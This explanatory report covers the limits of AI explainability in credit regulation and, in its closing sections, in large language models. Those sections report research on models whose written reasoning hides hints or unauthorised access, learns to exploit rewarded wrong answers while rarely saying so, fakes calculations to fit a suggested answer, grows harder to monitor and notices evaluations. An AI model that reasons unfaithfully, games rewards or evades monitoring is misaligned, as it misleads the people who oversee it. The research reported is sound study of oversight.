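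The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. A US bank therefore has much more freedom to decide how well its staff need to understand a model, but it must still give accurate reasons to an applicant it refuses.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which can act on a bank's behalf. By June, examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the term the administration now uses for AI.

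Under this framework, controls can increase with the damage a system could do, regardless of how advanced it is. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent with authority to make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of about nine factors that a bank might weigh when it classifies a use, along with others such as whether a decision can be reversed. The law firm adds that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

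### The Emirati rule on bought-in models

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) is much stricter. Under its *Model Governance* rules, if a bank buys a methodology from a third party and does not fully understand it, the bank must not consider it fit for purpose. The bank must also show that the methodology suits its own loans. If its staff lack the skills to manage a complex model, the bank should simplify or replace the model.

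The Central Bank of the UAE's rules on models are part of a set of standards for every licensed bank, whatever its size. Before a bank uses any model, including one it built itself, validators must make sure the results "can be explained". The central bank can take formal enforcement action against a bank that repeatedly fails to meet the standards.

A supplier might offer banks in the US, Canada and the UAE a credit model that predicts defaults well, without revealing how it works. In the US, good practice would include learning what the bank can about the design and checking the model's results against actual defaults, but supervisors wouldn't criticize a bank just for doing less. A Canadian bank could approve the model with extra controls or a written justification. An Emirati bank would have to reject it despite its accuracy.

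The Emirati rule gives suppliers a strong reason to explain their products, because they lose the sale if they don't. Its weak point is the word "methodology". A bank's staff might fully understand a method that adds up the results of 2,000 small decision trees, including how it builds each tree, and still be unable to tell why it rated one firm badly. On a narrow reading, the bank has understood the methodology and may buy the model. Whether staff must be able to explain that rating would then depend on the separate requirement that results be explainable, which also doesn't specify how explainable they must be.

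### Validation in place of explanation

The American approach has academic support. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators rely too heavily on explanation and should make validation a central requirement. Their reasons are partly practical, since a regulator can test whether a system's outputs are accurate and consistent even when nobody can explain how it works. Like Ghassemi and her co-authors, they also worry that explanations can give false reassurance.

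Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel sort systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. Many rules would favour an explainable system of unproven accuracy over an accurate one that is opaque. They would keep the unproven system out of high-stakes decisions and confine it to supervised trials. They would allow the opaque one, subject to tests before and after launch, independent auditors, and liability for the harm it causes. They don't want validation to become an excuse for secrecy, so they would still require explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

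The argument is persuasive in putting a model's performance ahead of its explainability, since a bank gains nothing from explaining a model that can't predict defaults. It is a weaker argument for doing without explanations, because a model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons.

Suppose the small-business model rates borrowers from one branch as very safe. The branch manager visits every applicant and turns away weak firms, so only 1% of her borrowers default. The model bases its rating on the branch and uses no information about the firms themselves. Validators test it on other loans from the same years and pass it because the predicted default rate of 1% matches the actual rate. The manager then retires, her successor approves almost everyone, and the true rate rises to 4%. By the time the defaults show up in monitoring, the branch may have made 2,000 more loans, of which about 80 will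 default instead of the 20 the model predicted.

A chart of the model's most influential inputs would have shown the branch near the top, and a validator could have asked why it mattered. OSFI warns of this kind of error, noting that AI models easily reproduce "unwarranted data relationships".

A better test would also have caught the problem, as supporters of validation can point out. If the validators had trained the model without that branch's data and then tested it there, its predictions would probably have been much worse. But they would first have had to suspect the branch, since a bank can't run every conceivable test. Even an explanation that is only roughly faithful can help by suggesting which tests to run. However, it can also fail to raise suspicion. If the model had used the firms' postcodes instead, the chart might have seemed to show a sensible use of information about the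 local economy.

Validation is also a better substitute for explanation when a bank learns quickly that its model is wrong. Suppose a model predicts that 0.5% of borrowers will default in a year, and the true rate is 1%. With 200,000 credit card customers, the bank expects 1,000 defaults and gets about 2,000, so the error is obvious within a year. With 200 large corporate loans, it expects one default. If the companies default independently of each other, the bank has about a 40% chance of seeing one or none, and the model will appear to have passed. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel themselves leave open how far anyone can establish validity in systems that keep changing. For large corporate loans, a supervisor who can neither read the model nor test it properly has good reason to exclude it from capital calculations or set a high floor for its results.

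## What one explanation can reveal about a complex model

A supervisor who doubts a bank's explanation can order more tests, but a refused applicant usually has only one decision and one explanation. She has to use them to predict how the model will treat her next time, and her prediction can be wrong even if the explanation is completely true.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. Her bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would have got it with $14,000 in her account. This counterfactual explanation is correct because the model approves her when the bank changes only her balance, to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

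### What her plan takes for granted

The applicant is relying on more than the bank told her. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, a property called monotonicity. She also assumes the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns a little more, which requires the counterfactual to be stable. She may expect similar people to get similar advice, so that a colleague with nearly the same age, pay and savings would also get a loan after saving another $10,000.

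All three assumptions fail for the invented model in this table.

| Application | Age | Income | Balance | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first application | 32 | $50,000 | $4,000 | Refuse |
| The same, with the advised balance | 32 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Approve |
| The same, with $2,000 more than advised | 32 | $50,000 | $16,000 | Refuse |
| Her second application, as planned | 34 | $55,000 | $14,000 | Refuse |
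| A colleague who has saved another $10,000 | 31 | $48,000 | $13,500 | Refuse |

The bank's explanation is still true because it covers only a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and exactly $14,000. Models that combine many decision trees can behave like this because each tree splits the data at its own thresholds, so a few unusual past borrowers can determine the result for a small group. If several people in their early thirties with about $16,000 defaulted, the model may reject similar applicants while approving those with slightly less.

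Günther and colleagues found such behaviour in a model trained on real data. They used Californian records to predict who earns a high income, with a single decision tree and with a random forest of 20 trees. In the single tree, the counterfactual they examined also held for people with somewhat different details, but in the forest, small changes undid it, and even working more hours could. They accept that a bank might be unlikely to use such an odd model, but the applicant can't tell from her explanation whether it does.

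### What an explanation rules out

In 2025, some of the same researchers proposed a definition of when a reader learns anything about the model from an explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) revises that definition. The revised version starts with all the models the applicant thinks the bank might be using. Her score rules out every model that would have scored her differently, which leaves a set called F_predict. The explanation then rules out every model for which it would be false, leaving a smaller set, F_explain.

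Now pick some other applicants at random, and list every combination of scores that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of picking a group for which F_explain allows fewer combinations:

Pr(F_explain on the group ⊊ F_predict on the group) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the second list contains everything in the first and at least one more item. This condition is easy to meet, since an explanation only has to rule out one possibility for how the model treats other people.

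Counterfactuals fail this test if the bank's model could be any continuous function (one without sudden jumps). The applicant knows that the model approves one exact combination of age, income and balance. For any scores she imagines for a thousand other applicants, some continuous function produces them all and still approves that combination, so she can't rule out any of those scores.

Gradient explanations, which report how steeply the score rises or falls with each input at the applicant's exact position, can fail too. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 in savings, but with a tiny ripple that moves it up and down by 0.001 about every $63. The ripple will hardly ever change a decision, but it is steep enough that the gradient could show anything from a rise of 0.11 per $1,000 to a fall of 0.09, depending on the applicant's exact balance. Günther and colleagues proved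 that gradients are informative about straight-line models but uninformative once the model may contain ripples of this kind, however small. The applicant has to know that the steepness itself changes slowly, and a limit on how steep the score can be doesn't guarantee that.

They proved similar results for SHAP, which is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth has a known limit. More explanations don't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number.

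The word "uninformative" can make these results sound stronger than they are, because the definition counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Suppose a bank reports that its model refuses 95% of applicants who have no checking account and less than $5,000 in savings. This rule is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because any particular group of applicants could all be exceptions. An applicant who fits the rule could still reasonably expect a refusal. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning from probabilities to future work.

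The theorems also assume that inputs vary continuously. In practice, ages are in whole years and balances are in cents, so another applicant could occasionally match the counterfactual exactly. An explanation can pass the test and still be useless, for example if it holds only within a dollar of the advised balance.

### A model that changes slowly

Counterfactuals become informative if the applicant knows how quickly the score can change and what score the changed application received. Suppose her score with $14,000 in her account is 0.05 above the bank's cut-off, and each $1,000 change in her balance can change the score by at most 0.01. A $5,000 change can then lower her score by at most 0.05, so it stays at or above the cut-off for any balance from $9,000 to $19,000.

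The advice therefore holds for any balance from $9,000 to $19,000 if her age and income stay the same. She has also learned that another $5,000 would have been enough, although the bank advised her to save $10,000.

Her plan also changes her age and income. Suppose the score can change by at most 0.01 per year of age and 0.005 per $1,000 of income. Two years and a $5,000 raise could lower it by 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.045, which leaves 0.005 of the original 0.05 margin, so she will get the loan if her balance is within $500 of $14,000. If saving takes her three years, the score could fall by 0.055, which is more than the margin. The guarantee then no longer covers her, though the model may still approve her.

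If her score had only just reached the cut-off at $14,000, the same limits would have guaranteed nothing. This is a problem because the usual practice is to search for the smallest change that reverses a decision. When the score varies continuously, that change brings the applicant exactly to the cut-off, with no margin. Günther and colleagues showed that a provably nearest counterfactual is always informative, but the information is that every smaller change would fail. Most software can't prove this, because it finds counterfactuals by approximate search. An applicant who wants reliable advice may be better off with a slightly larger change that leaves a margin.

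A guarantee that more savings would also work isn't enough. Günther and colleagues proved that monotonicity alone leaves a counterfactual uninformative, because it covers only people who match the applicant exactly in everything except savings. In two years, she won't match her old application either. The bank could promise more broadly that higher savings or income never lower anyone's score. Her raise then couldn't reduce the margin, and she could fall $3,000 short of $14,000 and still get the loan at 34.

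### Attributions that point the wrong way

An applicant also may not be able to tell from SHAP values whether raising or lowering an input would improve her score. This can happen even with a single input, without the interactions in the earlier lending rules. Suppose a model considers only savings and scores the applicant 0.40, while the average score is 0.60. SHAP attributes the whole gap of −0.20 to her savings. The score might rise steadily with savings, or it might fall at first from her current balance and then climb steeply, with the same average overall. Her SHAP value would be −0.20 in both cases, but saving another $1,000 would raise her score in the first case and lower it in the second.

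*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to methods with two properties. The attributions must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline, and when inputs don't interact, each attribution must depend only on its own input. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which is often used for neural networks.

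Suppose the applicant uses some rule to judge from these attributions whether more savings would help her. Let a be the rule's guaranteed chance of being right whenever more savings would help, whichever model the bank uses, and let b be its guaranteed chance whenever they would not. Tossing a coin gives a = b = ½. The theorem states that for every possible rule

a + b ≤ 1

so none can offer a better overall guarantee than guessing.

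The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include cases outside the range the applicant is asking about, which is nearly always true. The bank's model must also come from a family of models that can bend in different places, as neural networks can. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which SHAP correctly shows the direction of a feature's effect. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often SHAP gets the direction wrong in practice.

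Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a family of simple curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. They tested whether attributions showed which way a small change in an input would move the output, and whether the output would move noticeably. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not reliably.

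The better tools in FinRegLab's tests could identify inputs that mattered to a credit model. But a tool can do that without showing whether a small change to an input would raise or lower the score, which a refused applicant needs to know.

The bank can find it by running its model again with slightly higher savings. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that repeated runs like this work for one of their two tasks if the output can't change too fast. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. They estimate that if a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels of an image, about 20,000 runs would detect the response more than 90% of the time. For one person's savings, a few dozen runs would usually be enough.

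Even an attribution with the right sign describes only the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals can all give weight to inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose a lender records income that includes a regional living allowance, which is unrelated to default. A good model may subtract the allowance to recover basic pay. SHAP will then show that a large allowance lowered the applicant's score, which is true of the model but doesn't mean that people with large allowances are more likely to default.

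### What a short account of a whole model must miss

Rudin's argument that no explanation can match a complex model everywhere has a mathematical version. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program for a bank's model is a million bits long and an explanation takes only a thousand. If the explanation matched the model for every possible applicant, it would be a shorter program with the same outputs, which contradicts the assumption. So the explanation and the model must disagree about at least one applicant.

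The theorem holds for any kind of model, but it assumes that the explanation replaces the whole model. It also doesn't show where the explanation and the model disagree, how often they do or how much it matters. The theorem allows for a points table that differs from the model for one applicant in a billion, which would be an excellent explanation. If the model produces a score instead of a yes or no, the difference could be in the sixth decimal place.

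Rao concludes that regulation can't combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows only that the error is above zero. The theorem does show that no explanation can be much simpler than the model and still match it everywhere, so regulators can't reasonably demand one. Regulators who accept this could limit the complexity of models, set a tolerable error for each use, or stop expecting people to understand the models.

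Explaining a single decision avoids the problem. The statement that the model would have approved the applicant with $14,000 is short and exactly true, because it makes no claim about anyone else. Rao also shows that an explanation of a small neighbourhood can be much simpler than one of the whole model. If only the applicant's balance changes, and the score changes by at most 0.01 per $1,000, one number describes the score to within 0.05 for every balance within $5,000 of the applicant's.

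Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extended this kind of argument to include the model's performance. They measure the average amount of information needed to specify the right output once the input is known. Apart from small terms, this amount can't exceed the model's average prediction error, measured in bits, plus the length of a completely faithful explanation. Any completely faithful explanation of a system that performs well on a complex task must therefore be long.

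The limit matters most when the outputs are long, such as text or images. Whether a borrower defaults is a single yes or no, so the inequality allows a short, completely faithful explanation of a credit model. SCHUFA's points table is an example. Suzuki and Wang do not rule out partly faithful explanations, and they recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

### Explanation cards

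The bank can examine its own model, so it can work out how far its explanation holds. Günther and colleagues propose that the bank publish this on an explanation card, which would accompany the usual explanation and list the conclusions a reader may draw from it.

Their published credit card, made for a decision tree trained on German loan records, is for an applicant with no savings.

| Part of the card | Content |
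|---|---|
| Advice | Open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks (DM) |
| Where the advice holds | Savings above 100 DM also work, as long as she doesn't open a checking account |
| What makes no difference | Her housing and any other loans |
| What might undo the advice | Changes in her job, her number of dependants or other details |
| Who else gets the same advice | Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings |

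She learns that she can save more than 100 DM without risk, but that she might lose the loan if she opens a checking account. She could ask the lender to justify this strange condition. The card is less clear about age. It gives an age limit for similar applicants but none for the advice itself, so a 26-year-old can't tell whether turning 27 matters.

The bank can read these limits from a decision tree. It runs the changed application through the tree and records each test, such as whether savings are at least 100 DM. Any applicant with the same test results reaches the same endpoint and gets the same decision, so the tests define the region exactly. To find similar applicants who would benefit from the same advice, the bank takes those who reach the refused applicant's endpoint and keeps the ones whom the advised change would move to the approved endpoint.

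In a forest of hundreds of trees, this method guarantees the same result only for people who reach the same endpoint in every tree. The region covered by the guarantee could shrink to almost nothing, and the bank would need a less direct method to find a larger one.

A second card, from a tree that predicts income, shows why the stated limits matter. It explains a prediction of low income for a woman with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week. A master's degree and 32 hours a week would reverse the prediction, but the card guarantees this only if her education doesn't go beyond a master's. A doctorate could bring back the low-income prediction, which she would have had no reason to suspect without the card.

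### A SHAP card for a doctor

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for doctors who use a model to predict heart disease. Suppose the SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for 53-year-old patients. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were ten years older.

A change in age can alter the SHAP values of other inputs as well as its own. Suppose ten more years raised the SHAP value for age by 0.22 but lowered the one for chest pain during exercise by 0.40. The predicted score would fall by 0.18, although a chart of the SHAP values for age would show a rise. The chart matches the change in the prediction exactly only if the model is additive, meaning that it adds up separate contributions from each input.

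To see how close the model comes to this, the card's designers take the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient. They vary each patient's age, leave everything else unchanged and record how the prediction changes. The card shows the SHAP values for age between two dotted lines that mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can use the chart as a rough guide to how age affects the prediction only if the lines are close together.

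The lines are close together on the published card, which is for a patient with a score of 0.565 (any score above zero counts as sick). For another patient, the same model's SHAP chart rose with age while his predicted score fell, and the lines were far apart. Whether a doctor can trust this model's SHAP charts therefore varies from patient to patient.

This card offers weaker protection than the credit card. The dotted lines cover only the 50 patients the designers tested, a varied group of men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol between 157 and 325 mg/dl. A new patient within these ranges could fall outside the lines. The card is also quite technical, and Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested either kind of card with users. Doctors in earlier experiments often followed a biased model even when they had an explanation, so a second chart might not help them much.

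A company could also print a false card, but a stated region is easier to disprove than an ordinary explanation. If the bank's card covers everyone with $9,000 to $19,000 who otherwise matches the applicant, a single refusal within that region proves it wrong. The explanation given to the job applicant in the AI Act example didn't state whom it covered.

### Requiring a region of validity

A regulator could make such a region part of an explainability threshold. Rao suggests a rule should specify which inputs an explanation must cover, how much error it may contain and what form it may take. For refused loans, the rule could require the region to include changes that normally happen while someone follows the advice, such as two years of ageing and a modest pay rise. Günther and colleagues think cards could help companies meet Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act, although neither article mentions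 a region of validity.

The regulator would have to decide what counts as evidence of how fast a model's score can change. A bank with a complex model may be able to prove only a loose limit. If it can prove a limit of 0.05 per $1,000 instead of 0.01, the guaranteed range around $14,000 shrinks from $5,000 on each side to $1,000, even if the score actually changes slowly.

Testing could support a wider region if a small risk of error is acceptable. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 randomly chosen cases from the region through the model, and it approves them all. If 0.3% or more of the region were exceptions, the chance of this result would be below 5%. An explanation based on this test wouldn't satisfy the strict definition of an informative explanation, but an applicant could reasonably use it to plan.

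The bank may also retrain its model before she returns. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once match each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. In their example, income and debt-to-income ratio swap first place about half the time when a bank retrains its credit model on the same data. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), several accurate models of 10,000 simulated credit scores produced different SHAP rankings, even though a simple linear formula had generated the scores.

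Both results concern overall importance, not advice to one person. But they show that a new version of a model can differ from the old one in ways that don't show up in accuracy figures. A card should therefore carry an expiry date, and the bank should honour the card's advice until then, rerunning the old version if necessary.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would prefer that companies stop explaining black boxes to users after the fact. They want experts to verify a system's outputs, or developers to build models that people can understand directly. Like Rudin, they doubt that explanations of black boxes are faithful. A card partly addresses this doubt, because a bank can prove or test a claim about a limited region without imitating the whole model.

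The readable models they prefer are still the easier way to meet the requirement. The woman with 826 SCHUFA points has a margin of 50 points above the lower limit of the best class, and she can add up the effect of any change herself. A lender with a complex model would have to calculate such a margin for each refused applicant. If the model is so irregular that its advice holds only within a few dollars, the regulator could require the lender to find advice with a wider margin or use a simpler model.

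## Explaining the outputs of large language models

A credit model computes a score from a fixed list of inputs, so the score can be explained by showing how a particular input affected it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text, with no fixed list of inputs and often no single output to explain.

Suppose the logistics company from the AI Act example replaces its scoring software with a language model, which reads each application and recommends an interview or a rejection. The woman with the career break has sent a CV and a letter, about 900 words together. SHAP could estimate how much each word contributed to her rejection, but a word's meaning depends on the words around it, so she would learn very little from the figure for "not" or "two". The model also writes its recommendation one word or part of a word at a time. It uses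 billions of parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, the software picks one, and the process repeats. An explanation could cover the rejection itself, the paragraph around it or any word in that paragraph.

The software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same application can get a different recommendation on another run. Suppose the model would recommend an interview for this woman in 60% of runs, but did not in the run that decided her application. If the company adds a safety certificate to her CV and the next run recommends an interview, that does not show the certificate was decisive, because the unchanged CV had a 60% chance of the same result. To test the certificate's effect, the company would have to run both versions many times. With 100 runs of each, a difference between 60 and 65 recommendations could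 easily be chance, but a difference between 60 and 90 could not. The company could instead make the software pick the most probable word every time. That would make the results mostly repeatable but no better founded, and would hide how close the decision had been.

Unlike a credit model, a language model can also write its own explanation, so three different things can be taken as an explanation of the rejection.

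| Account | What it might contain | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons, which the model writes after its answer | "The applicant lacks a safety certificate" | Anyone who can use the model |
| Written reasoning, which the model produces before its answer | A page weighing her experience against her career break | The developer, and users if the developer shows it to them |
| Internal account, which researchers produce | A diagram in which a representation of career breaks makes "reject" more likely | Someone with access to the model's internals |

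### Reasons the model gives afterwards

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares a model's stated reasons with its internal computation. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, studied one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

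The researchers found no such procedure inside the model, which had instead worked along two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the answer, near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using a kind of memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The model can misdescribe how it adds without intending to deceive. It learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, and it learned to add through whatever adjustments in training made its answers more accurate. Nothing in this process forces its description to match its method.

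In Górski's terms, the school method is a good justification for the answer but a false account of its discovery. The false account hardly matters for a sum, because anyone can check that 95 is right, but a rejected applicant cannot check the decision about her in the same way.

Language models can also justify decisions they never made. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models descriptions of people in hiring, medical, credit and legal cases and asked them to explain a given decision about each person. Veldanda then asked the same models to justify the opposite decision on the same facts. They did so in 396 of 400 cases, and the other four were missing because of technical errors.

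An employer or lender that passes on a model's stated reasons as its own takes a legal risk, because the CJEU and Regulation B both require the reasons that actually affected the decision, which the model's stated reasons don't establish. They can still suggest what to test. If they include a missing certificate, the company can add one to the application, run both versions a hundred times and report the difference in outcomes, which doesn't depend on whether the model's account was accurate.

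### Explanations for different groups of people

Veldanda mainly asked whether models explain decisions equally well to everyone. He wrote 80 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a demographic detail, usually signalled by a name, and gave them to all five models. He then compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations on eight measures, including length, number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging and reading level.

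All eight measures showed statistically significant differences. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, and by 13.5 words in the median pair. But these figures don't show which person got the longer explanation, so they would be above zero even if a model treated every group alike. If explanation length varied for reasons unrelated to group, with a standard deviation of about 26 words, two explanations would still differ by about 30 words on average. Ruling this out would have required a comparison with pairs of names from the same group, which Veldanda does not report.

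The figures that take direction into account are weaker evidence of bias. Women received explanations that were on average 17 words longer than men's, with slightly more reasons. Muslims received about 1.5 fewer reasons than Christians, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. None of the reported differences for racial minorities or older people was significant. Four of 25 such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, compared with the one or so expected by chance.

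The differences between models are harder to dismiss. With Qwen3 32B, the two explanations differed by 74 words on average, compared with 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about another in the same situation. Even if this is unrelated to group membership, only one of the two applicants gets an explanation they can contest. Instructing the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone in the two models Veldanda tested with these instructions.

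An employer could reduce this unevenness by requiring a fixed form, such as three reasons with the evidence for each. That would make the explanations comparable but no more faithful to what the model did.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Since late 2024, developers have released "reasoning models", which write out their reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought is a better candidate for a true explanation than reasons written afterwards, because it is part of the input from which the model produces its answer, but it can still omit what decided that answer.

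In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer or a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

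Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

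These results mean that a factor's absence from the written reasoning is very weak evidence that it did not affect the answer. Suppose a hint changes 100 of 1,000 answers, and the written reasoning mentions it in only 25 of those 100. Of the other 975 answers, the hint changed 75, so the absence of a mention lowers the chance that it affected a given answer only from 10% to 7.7%. If the factor were a career break instead of a hint, the applicant would learn almost nothing about its effect from its absence in the reasoning.

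The written reasoning can also contain steps that the model chose to fit a conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the value of 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and told it they had already worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. Internally, it had started from the suggested 4 and worked back to a cosine that would produce it. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the answer is 3. The written steps look like an ordinary calculation, and a reader would have to check the cosine to find the error.

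A model's written reasoning is more useful for catching misbehaviour than for explaining a decision. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers monitor this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. A monitor needs only one revealing sentence, and an AI agent on a long task may write thousands. If a harmful plan has a 25% chance of appearing in the reasoning at each of ten independent steps, the monitor has a 94% chance of seeing it at least once. The steps probably aren't independent, because a model that omits its plan at one step is likely to omit it at the next. Still, the monitor has many chances, while a rejected applicant who reads the model's reasoning as an explanation depends on one short text being complete.

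Korbak and colleagues also warn that this opportunity may be fragile. For example, if developers reward reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to write such reasoning without behaving any better. They ask developers to consider how their decisions affect whether others can monitor a model.

The newest evidence suggests that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the institute's own pre-release tests. Neither source updates the figures from the hint experiment. But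 when a model can solve a problem without written steps, its success depends less on those steps being accurate, so regulators shouldn't assume that the 2025 percentages have improved.

### How researchers trace a model's computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model from its internal activity, without relying on anything it writes about itself. A single artificial neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so listing the active neurons explains very little. Lindsey and colleagues dealt with this problem in several steps. They illustrate these steps with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin".

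1. They train a substitute for part of the model, in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Only a few features are active at any time, and many respond to one recognisable idea.
2. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. One group of features responds to Texas, for example, and another to the word "capital".
3. For this one sentence, they calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final answer.
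4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features. The remaining diagram, or circuit, runs from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.
5. They go back to the original model, change the activity of one group and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model was using the state to find the capital, because a model that had only memorised "Austin" as the word to follow "Dallas" would not be expected to change its answer in this way. The diagram also contained a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which worked alongside the two-step route.

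The same method gave a convincing result in a medical case. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper right abdomen, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active in the model, although the description never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented. Unlike the heat maps that Ghassemi and her co-authors criticised, the pre-eclampsia features identify the concept that influenced the model.

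### How much such an account covers

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published examples are drawn from these successes. In another medical case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the researchers could not tell from the diagram whether the model had compared the two most likely diagnoses.

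Part of the problem is that the substitute doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, so the researchers add correction terms that nobody can interpret. It also leaves out the attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and takes their behaviour as given. A substitute may even reach the right answer by a different route from the original, in which case a diagram of the substitute would misdescribe the original.

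Interventions expose some of these errors, but they have limits too. While studying how the model declines to answer questions about people it has no information on, the researchers had to change some features far beyond their normal levels to get an effect. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse to name Michael Jordan's sport. A failed intervention means the diagram is incomplete or wrong. Even when an intervention succeeds, the researchers have found only something that can influence the answer, and they may have missed other influences.

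The work was also slow, taking a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's companion article *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). At three hours each, explaining 1,000 rejections would take one person almost two years, and a job application is far longer than the sentence about Dallas. An internal account is therefore impractical for routine letters to applicants, but it could be worthwhile for a supervisor investigating one serious incident.

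A newer method produces explanations that are much easier to read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn a pattern of internal activity into ordinary text, and a second copy to reconstruct the pattern from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close. If the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the pattern, it should contain some of what the pattern represents.

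Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some tests, the tool's text indicated that the model was treating its situation as an evaluation, although the model had not written this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with other methods, which was necessary because nothing in the tool's training directly rewards true descriptions. A text could include a plausible falsehood alongside the details that make reconstruction possible. The tool is best treated as a source of leads that an auditor then has to check.

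### Amodei's goal for 2027

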